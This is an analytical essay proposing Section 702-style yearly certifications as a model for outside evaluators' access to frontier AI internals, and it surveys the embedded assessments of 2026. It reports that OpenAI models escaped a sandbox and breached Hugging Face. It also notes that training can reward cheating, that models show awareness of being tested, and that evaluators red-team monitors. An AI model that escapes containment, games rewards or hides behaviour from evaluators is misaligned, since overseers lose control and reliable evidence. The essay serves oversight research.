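# Section 702's yearly certifications as a model for outside evaluators' access to the internals of AI models

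## What authorising by category means

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), added in 2008, lets American intelligence agencies collect the phone calls, emails and other messages of foreigners abroad, with the compelled help of US communications companies. Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certify broad categories of information, and a special court reviews the categories and the rules attached to them. Analysts then choose the people to target, without a judge approving each one. Section 702 is a very large working example of a standing authorisation, which is permission given in advance for a category of acts over a fixed period, so that each act needs no new approval.

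Oversight of artificial intelligence involves the same choice between asking permission every time and asking once a year. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, sometimes let outside evaluators test those models or examine how the company handles risk. When the work involves anything non-public, the two sides typically agree on it through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Evaluators could instead hold a standing permission that fixes the kinds of examination in advance and lets them choose the particular examinations. Section 702's long record shows how such a permission works and where it goes wrong.

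### One order per target, or one approval per category

FISA dates from 1978, and its original procedure is still in use. An agency that wants to tap a line or search premises inside the United States applies to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA Court), eleven federal district judges whom the Chief Justice designates. The application sets out facts about a particular target. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies, says the judge must find probable cause for two things: that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that such a power or agent uses, or is about to use, the phone line, account or building in question. In January 2025 the court refused an FBI application because the government had not shown the second for each of the places it wanted to monitor.

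Approving targets individually is slow and covers few people. In 2025 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's 278 probable-cause orders covered an estimated 606 targets. That count includes orders against Americans abroad, who also get an individual judicial finding.

Section 702 had an estimated 349,823 targets in the same year, up from 291,824 in 2024 and 268,590 in 2023. That is roughly 577 targets for every one under an individual order. The FISA Court issued three orders on the Section 702 certifications in 2025, two approvals and one refusal. The target figure is an imprecise count of people, though its order of magnitude is hardly in doubt. Agencies collect by "selector", such as a phone number or email address, and ODNI counts each selector as a separate target until an agency learns that several belong to one user. This inflates the count, but a target can also be a whole group,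 which lowers it.

Such numbers are possible partly because the judge no longer looks at each case and partly because the test for a target is easier to meet. Under Section 702, a target must be a foreigner whom the agency reasonably believes to be outside the United States and expects to possess, receive or communicate foreign intelligence information. The agency doesn't have to show that the target works for a foreign power or has done anything wrong. "Foreign intelligence information" is also a broad term, covering not only terrorism, sabotage and weapons proliferation but also information about a foreign power or territory that relates to US national defence or foreign affairs. An oil trader who hears early about her government's export plans could meet the Section 702 test, though she would probably fail the 1978 test.

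What the officials certify is correspondingly general. The topics approved so far are foreign governments and related entities, counterterrorism, the spread of weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, the international drug trade. Under the U.S. Code's *Procedures for targeting certain persons outside the United States*, where Section 702 now sits, a certification need not identify the specific facilities or places at which the agencies will direct the collection. The authorisation lasts up to one year. (The detailed contents of a certification are a matter of their own.)

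A category authorisation still involves hundreds of thousands of individual decisions. Before an agency collects from a selector, an analyst has to apply the court-approved targeting procedures to it and write down the facts behind the choice. ODNI is therefore right to insist that this is not bulk collection. But the analysts work for the agency that wants the information, and outsiders check only the rules beforehand and the record afterwards.

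Section 702 also prohibits some surveillance outright. Officials may not intentionally target anyone they know to be in the United States, or any American anywhere. They may not target a foreigner to get at a particular, known person inside the country. They also may not intentionally acquire a message when they know that the sender and all intended recipients are in the United States.

The government can collect messages between a foreign target and someone in the United States. If an analyst selects the email address of an adviser in a foreign ministry, and a professor in Ohio writes to that adviser about a conference, the government can obtain her message even though she is not a target and nobody has judged her to be of interest. This is called incidental collection, and it follows from the programme's design, since foreigners worth watching correspond with Americans. ODNI's yearly statistics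 cover targets, court orders and searches of the collected data, but not the number of Americans whose messages were collected this way, so the extent of incidental collection is much less clear than the size of the programme.

Section 702 has been out of force since 12 June 2026, when it lapsed because Congress did not act, as CBS News reported in *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). In November its supporters were trying to revive it through the yearly defence bill, according to Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026). Collection has continued regardless. The FISA Court had approved a one-year certification in March, and the law lets an approved certification run until it expires, even if Section 702 lapses first, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains.

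### What an AI model's internals are

In practice, a language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a program that calculates with them. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed until someone trains the model further. When a user sends a prompt, the program splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through many layers of arithmetic with the weights, and calculates a score for every token that might come next. The intermediate values, called activations, differ with every prompt and last only as long as the calculation. The user receives the final text.

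Some internals come from the model's training and use. During training, developers save intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights, and comparing them can show when a behaviour first appeared. Much of the later training takes place in training environments. A typical one might hold a software project with a set of tests. The model attempts a repair, the environment scores the attempt, and the training program shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. If the scoring rule is faulty, the training may reward cheating, and an evaluator who can only chat with the finished product is unlikely to find the fault. Internals also include logs, which are running records of training, of tests and of what the model did when staff or customers used it, and internal safety records such as incident reports.

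*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out the fairly settled vocabulary for describing how far an evaluator can see into a model.

With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs. This is enough to answer a question like "Can the model write working attack code for this software flaw?" if the model produces working code. If it doesn't, the evaluator learns much less, because a different prompt might have succeeded. Black-box access can still go well beyond what a customer gets. For Charnock and colleagues, it includes versions of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, the raw text of its reasoning, and the option to switch off the filters around it.

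Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, a partial view of activations, and the ability to train the model further on the evaluator's own data. A question for this level is "How often would the model start to comply with a request that it nearly always refuses?" Say the true rate is one in 10,000. An evaluator who samples 1,000 answers will see no compliance at all with probability

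0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90,

so nine times out of ten the test comes back clean. A service that received a million such requests would nevertheless see about a hundred lapses. Token probabilities offer a shortcut. The probability of a given opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken after the ones before it:

P(opening | prompt) = p(t₁ | prompt) × p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × …

The evaluator can compute the probability of a compliant opening without waiting for it to turn up by chance. This method works best for short openings, because a long answer can be worded in countless ways, each with a minute probability, and the probability of one wording is only a lower bound on the answer's total probability.

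White-box access is full access to a model's weights, activations and architecture. Evaluators can read and change the activations, use gradients to measure how much a small change in an internal value would alter the output, and retrain the model towards any objective they choose. When a model fails a test of a dangerous skill, they can investigate whether the skill is missing or hidden by altering the activations to see whether it appears, or by looking for internal patterns that go with false answers. Charnock and colleagues point to experiments in which methods of this sort uncovered capabilities that input-output testing had missed. However, a pattern that picks out lies in a laboratory collection of examples may not pick them out elsewhere.

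These levels describe access to the model, but a good part of the internals lies outside them. An evaluator could have all the weights and still not know whether the company's staff had ignored a warning. Charnock and colleagues therefore treat access to the model, information about it (its training data, its deployment settings, the developer's own test results, its safeguards) and the time allowed for the work as three separate matters. Access can also be black-box even when the system is internal, as when an evaluator can only send prompts to a checkpoint that ordinary users never see. Brundage and colleagues go further than Charnock and colleagues and include training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. A category permission for evaluators would have to name records and systems as well as a depth of access to the model.

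Deeper access also exposes more confidential information. An evaluator may be able to work out details of a model's size and architecture from token probabilities alone, and perhaps recover some of the weights from activations and gradients. Charnock and colleagues think developers can contain most of this risk, for instance by having evaluators work on site or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. They also note that someone who evaluates several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to the next. If the logs contain customers' conversations, an evaluator who reads them to study the model will also read what customers wrote, which is a form of incidental collection.

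### The parts side by side

The right-hand column of the table is a design on paper and does not describe existing policy.

| Part | Under Section 702 | Possible counterpart in evaluator access |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | Two senior officials authorise a category of foreign intelligence for up to a year | A yearly document authorises categories of examination, such as tests for hacking skills or reviews of training environments |
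| Court review | The FISA Court checks the certification and its procedures against the statute and the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches | A body independent of developer and evaluator checks the access rules |
| Targeting | Analysts choose whom to collect from and record their reasons | Evaluators choose which models, checkpoints and records to examine and record how each choice fits a category |
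| Directive | The government orders a communications company to help | An order or binding commitment obliges the developer to open its systems |
| Minimisation | Rules govern how agencies keep, share and delete what they collect | Rules govern what evaluators may keep and publish, above all trade secrets and customers' conversations |
| Audit | Government lawyers review decisions, and the FISA Court and Congress receive reports of errors | An outside body reviews the access records, and both sides report breaches |

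The two arrangements may have matching parts, but they differ in who watches whom. Under Section 702, the state watches private people in secret. Officials file the certification under seal, and a company that receives a directive has to protect the secrecy of the collection. When outside evaluators examine an AI company, the company knows they are there. It has lawyers and controls the servers, and the evaluators may need its goodwill to get their next engagement.

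An AI developer would be the subject of the inquiry as well as the holder of the material, whereas a communications provider under Section 702 only holds other people's messages. The developer would therefore have more reason to resist and more opportunity to alter or remove material before evaluators see it.

Most of the safeguards in Section 702 restrain powerful surveillance agencies. Evaluators usually have little power. Charnock and colleagues describe limited access to models, limited and often unverifiable information, and days to do work that needs weeks. The directive, which compels cooperation, is therefore more important to the AI version than its single row in the table implies. This difference in power also leaves open whether a surveillance law is the best model, since other fields have standing inspectors whose subjects know about them.

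## How outside evaluators get access now

An outside evaluator who wants to see inside a frontier AI company needs the company's permission. The two sides agree on who gets access, for how long and to what, and they usually start again for the next project. This resembles FISA's original case-by-case procedure, except that the company being examined, rather than a judge, decides each request.

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly asked for modest access. They sent prompts to a nearly finished model shortly before its release and reported how it answered. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains the limits of such testing. A company's own staff may use a model long before the public does, so an unsafe model can do damage before any outsider has tested it. Much of the risk also depends on the controls around the model, such as whether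 the company's monitoring covers everything the model does. The model may also recognise that it is being tested.

An embedded assessment goes further. The evaluators work inside the developer, usually at its offices, with access like that of its own staff.

### The first assessments, March to August 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, carried out the first one in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks red-teaming (attacking with permission, to find weak points) part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks such as programming on their own. An Anthropic employee proposed the idea, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Neither side committed to repeating the exercise, so *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research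 organisation GovAI, classes it as an ad hoc assessment.

Around the same time, METR was gathering material for its wider risk report on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning, and answered a detailed questionnaire about how it used and monitored AI. Any company could leave the exercise silently, for any reason, until it had approved the non-public information that would go into the report. METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with these companies, and that this influenced both the exit option and how hard it argued over redactions. The four companies did concede the right to approve the public report, which some companies had held in earlier arrangements.

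In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their sandbox, the closed-off environment meant to contain them, and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then investigated how the models had behaved. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes this as the only outside investigation of the breach. Three researchers had six days in OpenAI's offices to work on seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved.

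Charnock and colleagues recount that the original plan was for two days, but OpenAI agreed to two more visits so that the researchers could clarify questions and address limitations in earlier versions of their report. Even so, the researchers had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They also had no access to the model, which was probably the worst limit. Transcripts record what a model did, but to find out why, an investigator would want to rerun the same situation with one detail changed.

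One employee each from METR and Redwood also spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring, and METR published an account of the work in October. This test and the one at Anthropic both revealed previously unknown weaknesses.

### The September pledges and what came of them

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei said Anthropic would do this whether or not others followed, and promised desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk-assessment teams. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's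 chief executive, also promised employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support but committed to little.

Gyges doubted that METR could be a real check on Anthropic, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. Amodei had cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, but banks can't remove those supervisors.

Companies also signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence that month. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the signatories pledged to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators, a looser promise than employee-like access. Ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for the work. One area was its safety cases, structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity.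 Another was its safeguards, for which *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had grey-box access in mind.

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the material and report their conclusions. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

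The first results came within three weeks. Anthropic had given METR a private version of its August risk report and much other non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it also publicly disagreed with Anthropic, calling it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The evidence is harder for outsiders to judge because, in a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative for its risk conclusions.

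OpenAI followed on 16 November with four agreements, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The most detailed terms concern Apollo Research, an evaluator that looks for signs that models work against their developers. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months with "scoped rules of access". They will examine whether training rewards a model for subverting its developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's own staff use the models, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. For the first stage, OpenAI will make available selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, records of changes to training, and researchers who can explain the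 context, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

METR's agreement with OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model learned from scores on its attempts at tasks. METR may sample checkpoints from the run, transcripts of the model's attempts, and monitoring records. It sets its own priorities within that access, and OpenAI has provisionally agreed to a further test of its monitoring. Goodfire, a company that studies what goes on inside models, will analyse internals to help monitor and debug training. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the job looks a lot like contract work.

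Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has the shortest pilot and the most plainly stated terms. For six weeks from early December, its staff will examine a selection of OpenAI's internal alignment tests, which check for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. They get a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, along with many transcripts and the safety-case documents. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its staff may ask for more and that OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI turned down. It can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

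All of the arrangements in the table are voluntary, so the developer can refuse under any of them. They differ in what the evaluator can do after a refusal and in how much it can decide without asking the developer.

| Assessment in 2026 | Staff | Duration | Open to the evaluators | Who may refuse a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | One | Three weeks | Part of the monitoring and security systems for internal agents | Anthropic |
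| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August | Three | Six days, with two planned | Transcripts and other data bearing on seven agreed questions, but not the main model | OpenAI |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, published in October | Two | Three weeks | Internal monitoring system | OpenAI |
| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six | Ongoing | Internal tools and systems, with employee-like access | Anthropic |
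| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Six | Four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring systems | OpenAI, which also approves the employees they may talk to |
| Goodfire at OpenAI, from November | Interpretability researchers | Continuing collaboration | Model internals, for work on training runs | OpenAI |
| METR at OpenAI, from November | METR staff | Two assessments intended | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | OpenAI, though METR sets priorities within the agreed access |
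| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety-case documents | OpenAI, with a route of appeal to a board committee |

### What "employee-like" means

Giving evaluators the same access as an employee is a vague standard unless it specifies which employee. In any company with security controls, an engineer who trains models and a lawyer who reviews contracts can open very different files and systems. Charnock and colleagues compare the evaluator with staff who do similar risk assessments, or with senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended. They have three kinds of access in mind: evaluators would use internal systems directly, read documents such as incident reports and board minutes, and learn from staff by talking to them, sitting in on meetings and perhaps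 reading internal messages.

Access to saved checkpoints matters because it lets evaluators see how a model's behavior changes during training. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2025 model o3, which voiced awareness of being tested 2% of the time early in one stage of training and over 20% of the time later on. Such tendencies can also grow during training and then become hidden before the model is finished, if the model stops stating its reasoning openly.

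Their proposal also says that, by default, evaluators should receive any further information they ask for. If the developer has a specific reason to refuse, it should tell them the reason. This default probably matters more than the initial list of systems, because nobody can write a complete list before the work starts. Transluce's terms have the opposite default, under which the list is fixed and the developer decides on anything beyond it.

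Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint about the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx argues that staff tell an evaluator what it has overlooked, which is hard to do through a list of approved contacts.

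Mowshowitz is glad the pilot exists, since nobody forced OpenAI into it, and thinks the partners are well chosen. But he says the pilot doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, which he finds plausible, and did not mention the pledge of 12 September.

OpenAI sees the pilot as a start. It told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and they can use a set procedure to get official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen for their importance to key safety claims.

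That is a defensible way to run an assessment, but it isn't what Altman promised. An evaluator with a stake in OpenAI's goodwill says so in its own announcement, which nearly settles the question. It is less clear whether the access is enough for the work, and the answer will differ among the four evaluators. METR can follow its own leads through a very large training run, while Transluce gets a selection of tests and six weeks. Access to Slack is a harder question than the critics acknowledge, because internal channels mix safety matters with personal information and business strategy. OpenAI could still open the channels where its safety teams discuss the systems under assessment, which would greatly weaken the objection.

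### The case for agreeing access in advance

Charnock and colleagues want developers and evaluators to agree on terms before an assessment begins. The terms would cover the evaluators' access, handling of information, independence and legal protection, and would include a procedure for getting more access when evaluators find something unexpected.

Their argument is most persuasive for incidents. After a breach, investigators may need transcripts, model checkpoints, the environment where it happened and a lot of computing power. Evaluators who are already inside the developer know its systems, and their contracts may already be in place. Their earlier work may also have exposed problems with accounts and permissions, so nobody has to solve them during an emergency. The developer gains too. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face breach temporarily slowed its model development and caused great cost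 and delay to its research.

An assessment can be fixed in length, flexible or continuous. A fixed period is easy to plan and staff, and a company may agree to it more readily, but the evaluator has to guess the length before understanding the systems, and the work stops on the agreed date even if it is unfinished. A flexible assessment continues until it meets agreed criteria, such as finishing a set of tests. This lets evaluators pursue a surprising finding, though the parties may then argue about when the evidence suffices. In a continuous assessment the evaluators stay, like the resident inspectors in American meat plants and nuclear power stations. Charnock and colleagues prefer this option because developers change their models, tools and monitoring so often that a report is soon out of date. However, evaluators must commit staff indefinitely, and familiarity may weaken their independence.

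Where evaluators can't yet be present continuously, their visits can be timed in several ways. Visits at the developer's discretion are easy to arrange but give little assurance. A regular schedule makes results comparable over time, but it also gives the company time to prepare. Visits can instead follow a trigger, such as a large jump in capability or the failure of a safety control. Many triggers are visible only to the developer, however, so the evaluator depends on being told. Unannounced visits come closest to showing ordinary working conditions. Charnock and colleagues warn that they would be hard to organise, because the company may first need to vet the visitors and set up devices and supervision. A standing authorisation would remove most of that difficulty, because the company would have vetted and equipped the visitors months before.

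Deeper access has drawbacks, and developers worry most about security. Embedding evaluators on site has a security advantage over remote access. Remote evaluators need credentials that work over the internet, and an attacker who steals them may gain access to the model. Evaluators on site can use company laptops in a supervised room. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, for public models, and had later probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. It believes they reached no sensitive information.

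Intellectual property is harder to protect on site. An evaluator in the office overhears conversations and learns how engineers solve problems, and redaction can't prevent that. Developers can restrict accounts to what the work requires, log what evaluators do, check what leaves the building and keep visitors away from unrelated projects. They can also impose a waiting period before an evaluator joins a competitor. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strict enough rules, an evaluator might in some respects be a smaller risk than an employee, who may be free to join a competitor immediately.

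Legal risk is harder to reduce. Once a company has shared board minutes or an incident report with an evaluator, a court may be able to demand them. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over its security consultant's report on a data breach. Evaluators may also find that a company's public assurances are false, and Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will largely have to live with that risk, since evaluations are meant to find such things. But under a voluntary system, only the companies that grant access carry the risk. That unfairness is an argument for legally requiring all of them to grant access.

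The most ordinary burden of giving evaluators access is staff time. The company has to vet, equip and supervise them, much as it does new employees, and its engineers have to answer their questions. The burden may be greater for the evaluators' own organisations, because few are qualified and anyone working inside a developer is unavailable for other work. Standard contracts and a single contact person at the company would save some of this time.

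### Scope, speed and selection

Case-by-case bargaining sets the scope when the evaluator knows least. The researchers at OpenAI agreed on seven questions before they had seen much of the evidence, and then needed extra visits and a fuller set of transcripts. The areas a developer most wants to protect are also the easiest to leave out. Sandboxes and agents' permissions were central to the Hugging Face breach. Charnock and colleagues recommend assessing such controls systematically, but in September they knew of no trial of this.

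Evaluators have reason to negotiate for more queries and computing power as well as deeper access. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to carry out three auditing tasks, and varied each network's size, number of queries and level of access to the audited model. For estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people, more queries and a larger auditing network helped more than deeper access. For detecting lies by four large language models, access to a single hidden layer gave most of the benefit. But when the task was to find out whether a developer had passed off the answer to a different input as the model's real answer, access to the internals was decisive. The models in the first and last tasks were small classifiers, so the exact trade-offs are not a reliable guide to frontier systems. Still, extra computing power looks like a poor substitute for access when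 the evaluator has reason to distrust the developer.

Transluce's six-week pilot starts nearly twelve weeks after Altman's pledge. Part of the delay comes from choosing partners and writing protocols for a new kind of assessment. Anthropic needed only about a month to bring in METR, with which it had already worked for a year on reviews of its risk reports. This fits GovAI's argument that existing arrangements save time, but it also means that companies can most quickly admit the evaluators they know best.

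METR took part in five of the eight assessments in the table, and all eight were at Anthropic or OpenAI. With so few cases, this may reflect METR's expertise as much as anyone's preference, and outsiders can't tell because developers invite evaluators privately. Developers also influence when reviews happen. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company may be more willing to commission an ad hoc review when it expects a favourable result.

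Companies can also influence which assessments the public hears about. Four companies appear in METR's spring risk report, but because participants could withdraw without public notice, a reader could not know whether a fifth had started and left. Charnock and colleagues list exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before publication, among the ways to reduce its legal risk. Such a clause would encourage companies to volunteer, but it would also let them withdraw as soon as the evaluators found something serious.

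## The yearly certification

Evaluators have little to plan on when a company can withdraw from an assessment at any moment. Under Section 702, a document called a certification fixes the terms of surveillance for up to a year at a time. Completed certifications are largely secret, but the law that lists their contents is public and shows what officials may leave out.

### What the officials sign

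The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence jointly authorise the collection. Both serve the president, so requiring both signatures does more to establish who is responsible than to divide power. The two officials give the FISA Court a written certification under oath, supported where appropriate by a sworn statement from another senior national security official.

The U.S. Code lists seven things to which they must attest, and four of them are about rules:

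- The targeting procedures are reasonably designed to limit collection to targets believed to be abroad and to keep out messages known to be entirely domestic.
- The minimisation procedures meet FISA's definition.
- Internal guidelines exist to make staff respect the law's prohibitions and apply for an individual order when they need one.
- All of these are consistent with the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches.

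The officials also swear that the collection complies with the prohibitions, that it involves the help of a communications provider (a term Congress widened in 2024), and that obtaining foreign intelligence is "a significant purpose" of it. A significant purpose need not be the main one, so an agency may have other aims.

Officials send the procedures to the court with the certification. Under the law, they are expected to file 30 days before the start date, but if important intelligence might otherwise be lost, they can start collecting at once and send the certification within seven days. They can also amend a certification at any time and use the new version before the court has ruled on it.

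Some of the prohibitions depend on motive, such as the ban on reverse targeting, which means targeting a foreigner to get at a known person inside the United States. Suppose analysts are curious about a student in Chicago whose brother works for a ministry in Islamabad. They may select the brother's account if they expect foreign intelligence from it, and they will then receive whatever she writes to him, but they may not select it because they want to read her messages. The collection is identical in both cases, so a reviewer has to rely on the analyst's recorded reasons.

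Agencies also may not collect messages that only mention a target, such as an email between two other people that contains the target's address. From 2018 to 2024, the law allowed agencies to restart this "abouts" collection with the court's approval and notice to Congress. The 2024 renewal removed that option, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

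A certification does not have to name facilities or places, so an analyst can add a target's new email account without going back to the court. The law also does not require the officials to state who the targets are, how many there will be, or why other methods would fail.

Section 703, a neighbouring provision for targeting Americans abroad that lapsed together with Section 702, required much more. Applicants had to identify or describe the target, set out the facts behind the suspicion, name the type of intelligence sought, and certify that normal investigative techniques could not reasonably obtain it. They also had to disclose known information that might count against the request, and the surveillance could last no more than 90 days per application. They did not have to name the facilities to be monitored. Control can therefore be fairly strict even when the application leaves out places,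 but it is much looser when officials also leave out the person and the reasons.

### The certified categories

The required contents of a certification don't include the subject of the intelligence, but in practice officials certify by subject. Three of the four public categories (foreign governments, counterterrorism and weapons of mass destruction) fit FISA's original definition of foreign intelligence information.

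In April 2024, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which renewed Section 702 for two years, added drugs to the definition of foreign intelligence information. The definition now covers the international production, distribution and financing of illicit synthetic drugs, opioids, cocaine and other drugs that drive overdose deaths, as well as their precursors. Before the change, information about a cartel's chemist had to qualify in some other way, for instance by bearing on US relations with the country. Information about a foreign broker who sells only precursor chemicals now clearly falls within the definition, while information about a cannabis smuggler probably doesn't. The drug category followed in 2025, after officials drafted it within the new definition and the court approved it.

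Outsiders can't tell how much the older categories cover. A fact sheet by Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, lists hackers among the programme's targets, alongside spies, terrorists, weapons proliferators and cartel leaders. None of the four public categories is about hacking. Hackers who work for a foreign government easily fit the category for governments, but it is less clear which category would cover a purely criminal gang.

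### The lapse of June 2026

One of the programme's two expiry dates is the end of the yearly authorisation. Officials who want another authorisation should file the new certification at least 30 days before that date, if practicable. The old authorisation then stays in force until the court rules, so a delay in court can't create a gap between the two.

Congress has also always given Section 702 itself an end date, or sunset, and has generally used renewals to change the law. Its forerunner, the Protect America Act of 2007, was set to last 180 days and expired in February 2008. Congress passed Section 702 that July and extended it in 2012, 2018, 2023 and 2024, the last time until 20 April 2026.

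In March 2026 the FISA Court approved the programme for another year, in an order that is still secret. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, spent weeks trying to win over privacy-minded members of his party, but their defections sank both a five-year extension and an 18-month one, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. *Public Law 119-84* (2026) then extended the deadline by ten days, to 30 April. The House passed a three-year renewal, which the Senate declined to take up, according to The Washington Times (2026). Hours before the deadline, the House voted 261 to 111 for a second short extension, *S. 4465* (2026), which moved the deadline to 12 June.

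President Trump had meanwhile chosen Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and loyalist, to lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily. Democratic support for renewal collapsed, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). The director is one of the two people who sign the certifications, so Congress had reason to care who held the post, though Republicans complained that a quarrel over one appointment was endangering a vital programme.

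On 5 June, a procedural vote on extending Section 702 failed in the Senate, where seven Republicans joined the Democrats (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). Six days later, the House rejected a last extension that would have run only to 2 July (bill text, Congressional Record). Democratic leaders said they could not vote for renewal without significant reforms (Axios, *House rejects last-ditch FISA extension ahead of Friday deadline*, 2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, blamed the Republican leadership for refusing to let the House vote on reforms (*FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*, 2026). Section 702 lapsed at the end of 12 June for the first time since 2008.

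Section 404(b) of Congress's *FISA Amendments Act of 2008* (as amended to 2024), the law that created Section 702, allowed collection to continue. Under this clause, any order, authorisation or directive already issued "shall continue in effect" until its expiry date. The old rules also still apply to the remaining collection. The FISA Court can enforce directives, companies that obey them have legal protection, and, under the U.S. Code, the reporting duties continue until the Attorney General certifies that collection has ended.

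Some commentators wondered whether companies might stop cooperating anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) cites a precedent from 2008, when a company resisted a directive issued under the Protect America Act, which had since expired. The FISA Court held that very similar transitional wording preserved both the directive and the court's power over it.

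The last day of the current authority is 17 March 2027, according to Sledge. After that, without a new law, the government would generally need an individual order for each target, which would end the programme as it exists.

By early December 2026 nobody had reported a renewal. Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wanted Congress to act before the newly elected members arrived in January. Himes wanted this because he expected a law passed in early 2027 to be "a very different 702", as quoted by Baratta. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has long sought a warrant requirement, opposed renewal without major reforms and told Sledge that he had never felt so close to achieving them.

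One of the rival bills would extend Section 702 unchanged. Another would require officials to get a warrant before searching the collected data for information about an American, and would narrow the range of companies that can receive directives.

### How well the sunset worked

Two days after the lapse, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin spoke of the highest threat level ever, and the Senate Republican Leader's *From Record-Breaking Shutdowns to Blocking FISA and the NDAA* used his remark against the Democrats. The lapse can't have contributed much to the threat, since the same agencies were collecting under the same certification as the week before. Stopping collection would matter more, since the government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702, according to NPR's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*.

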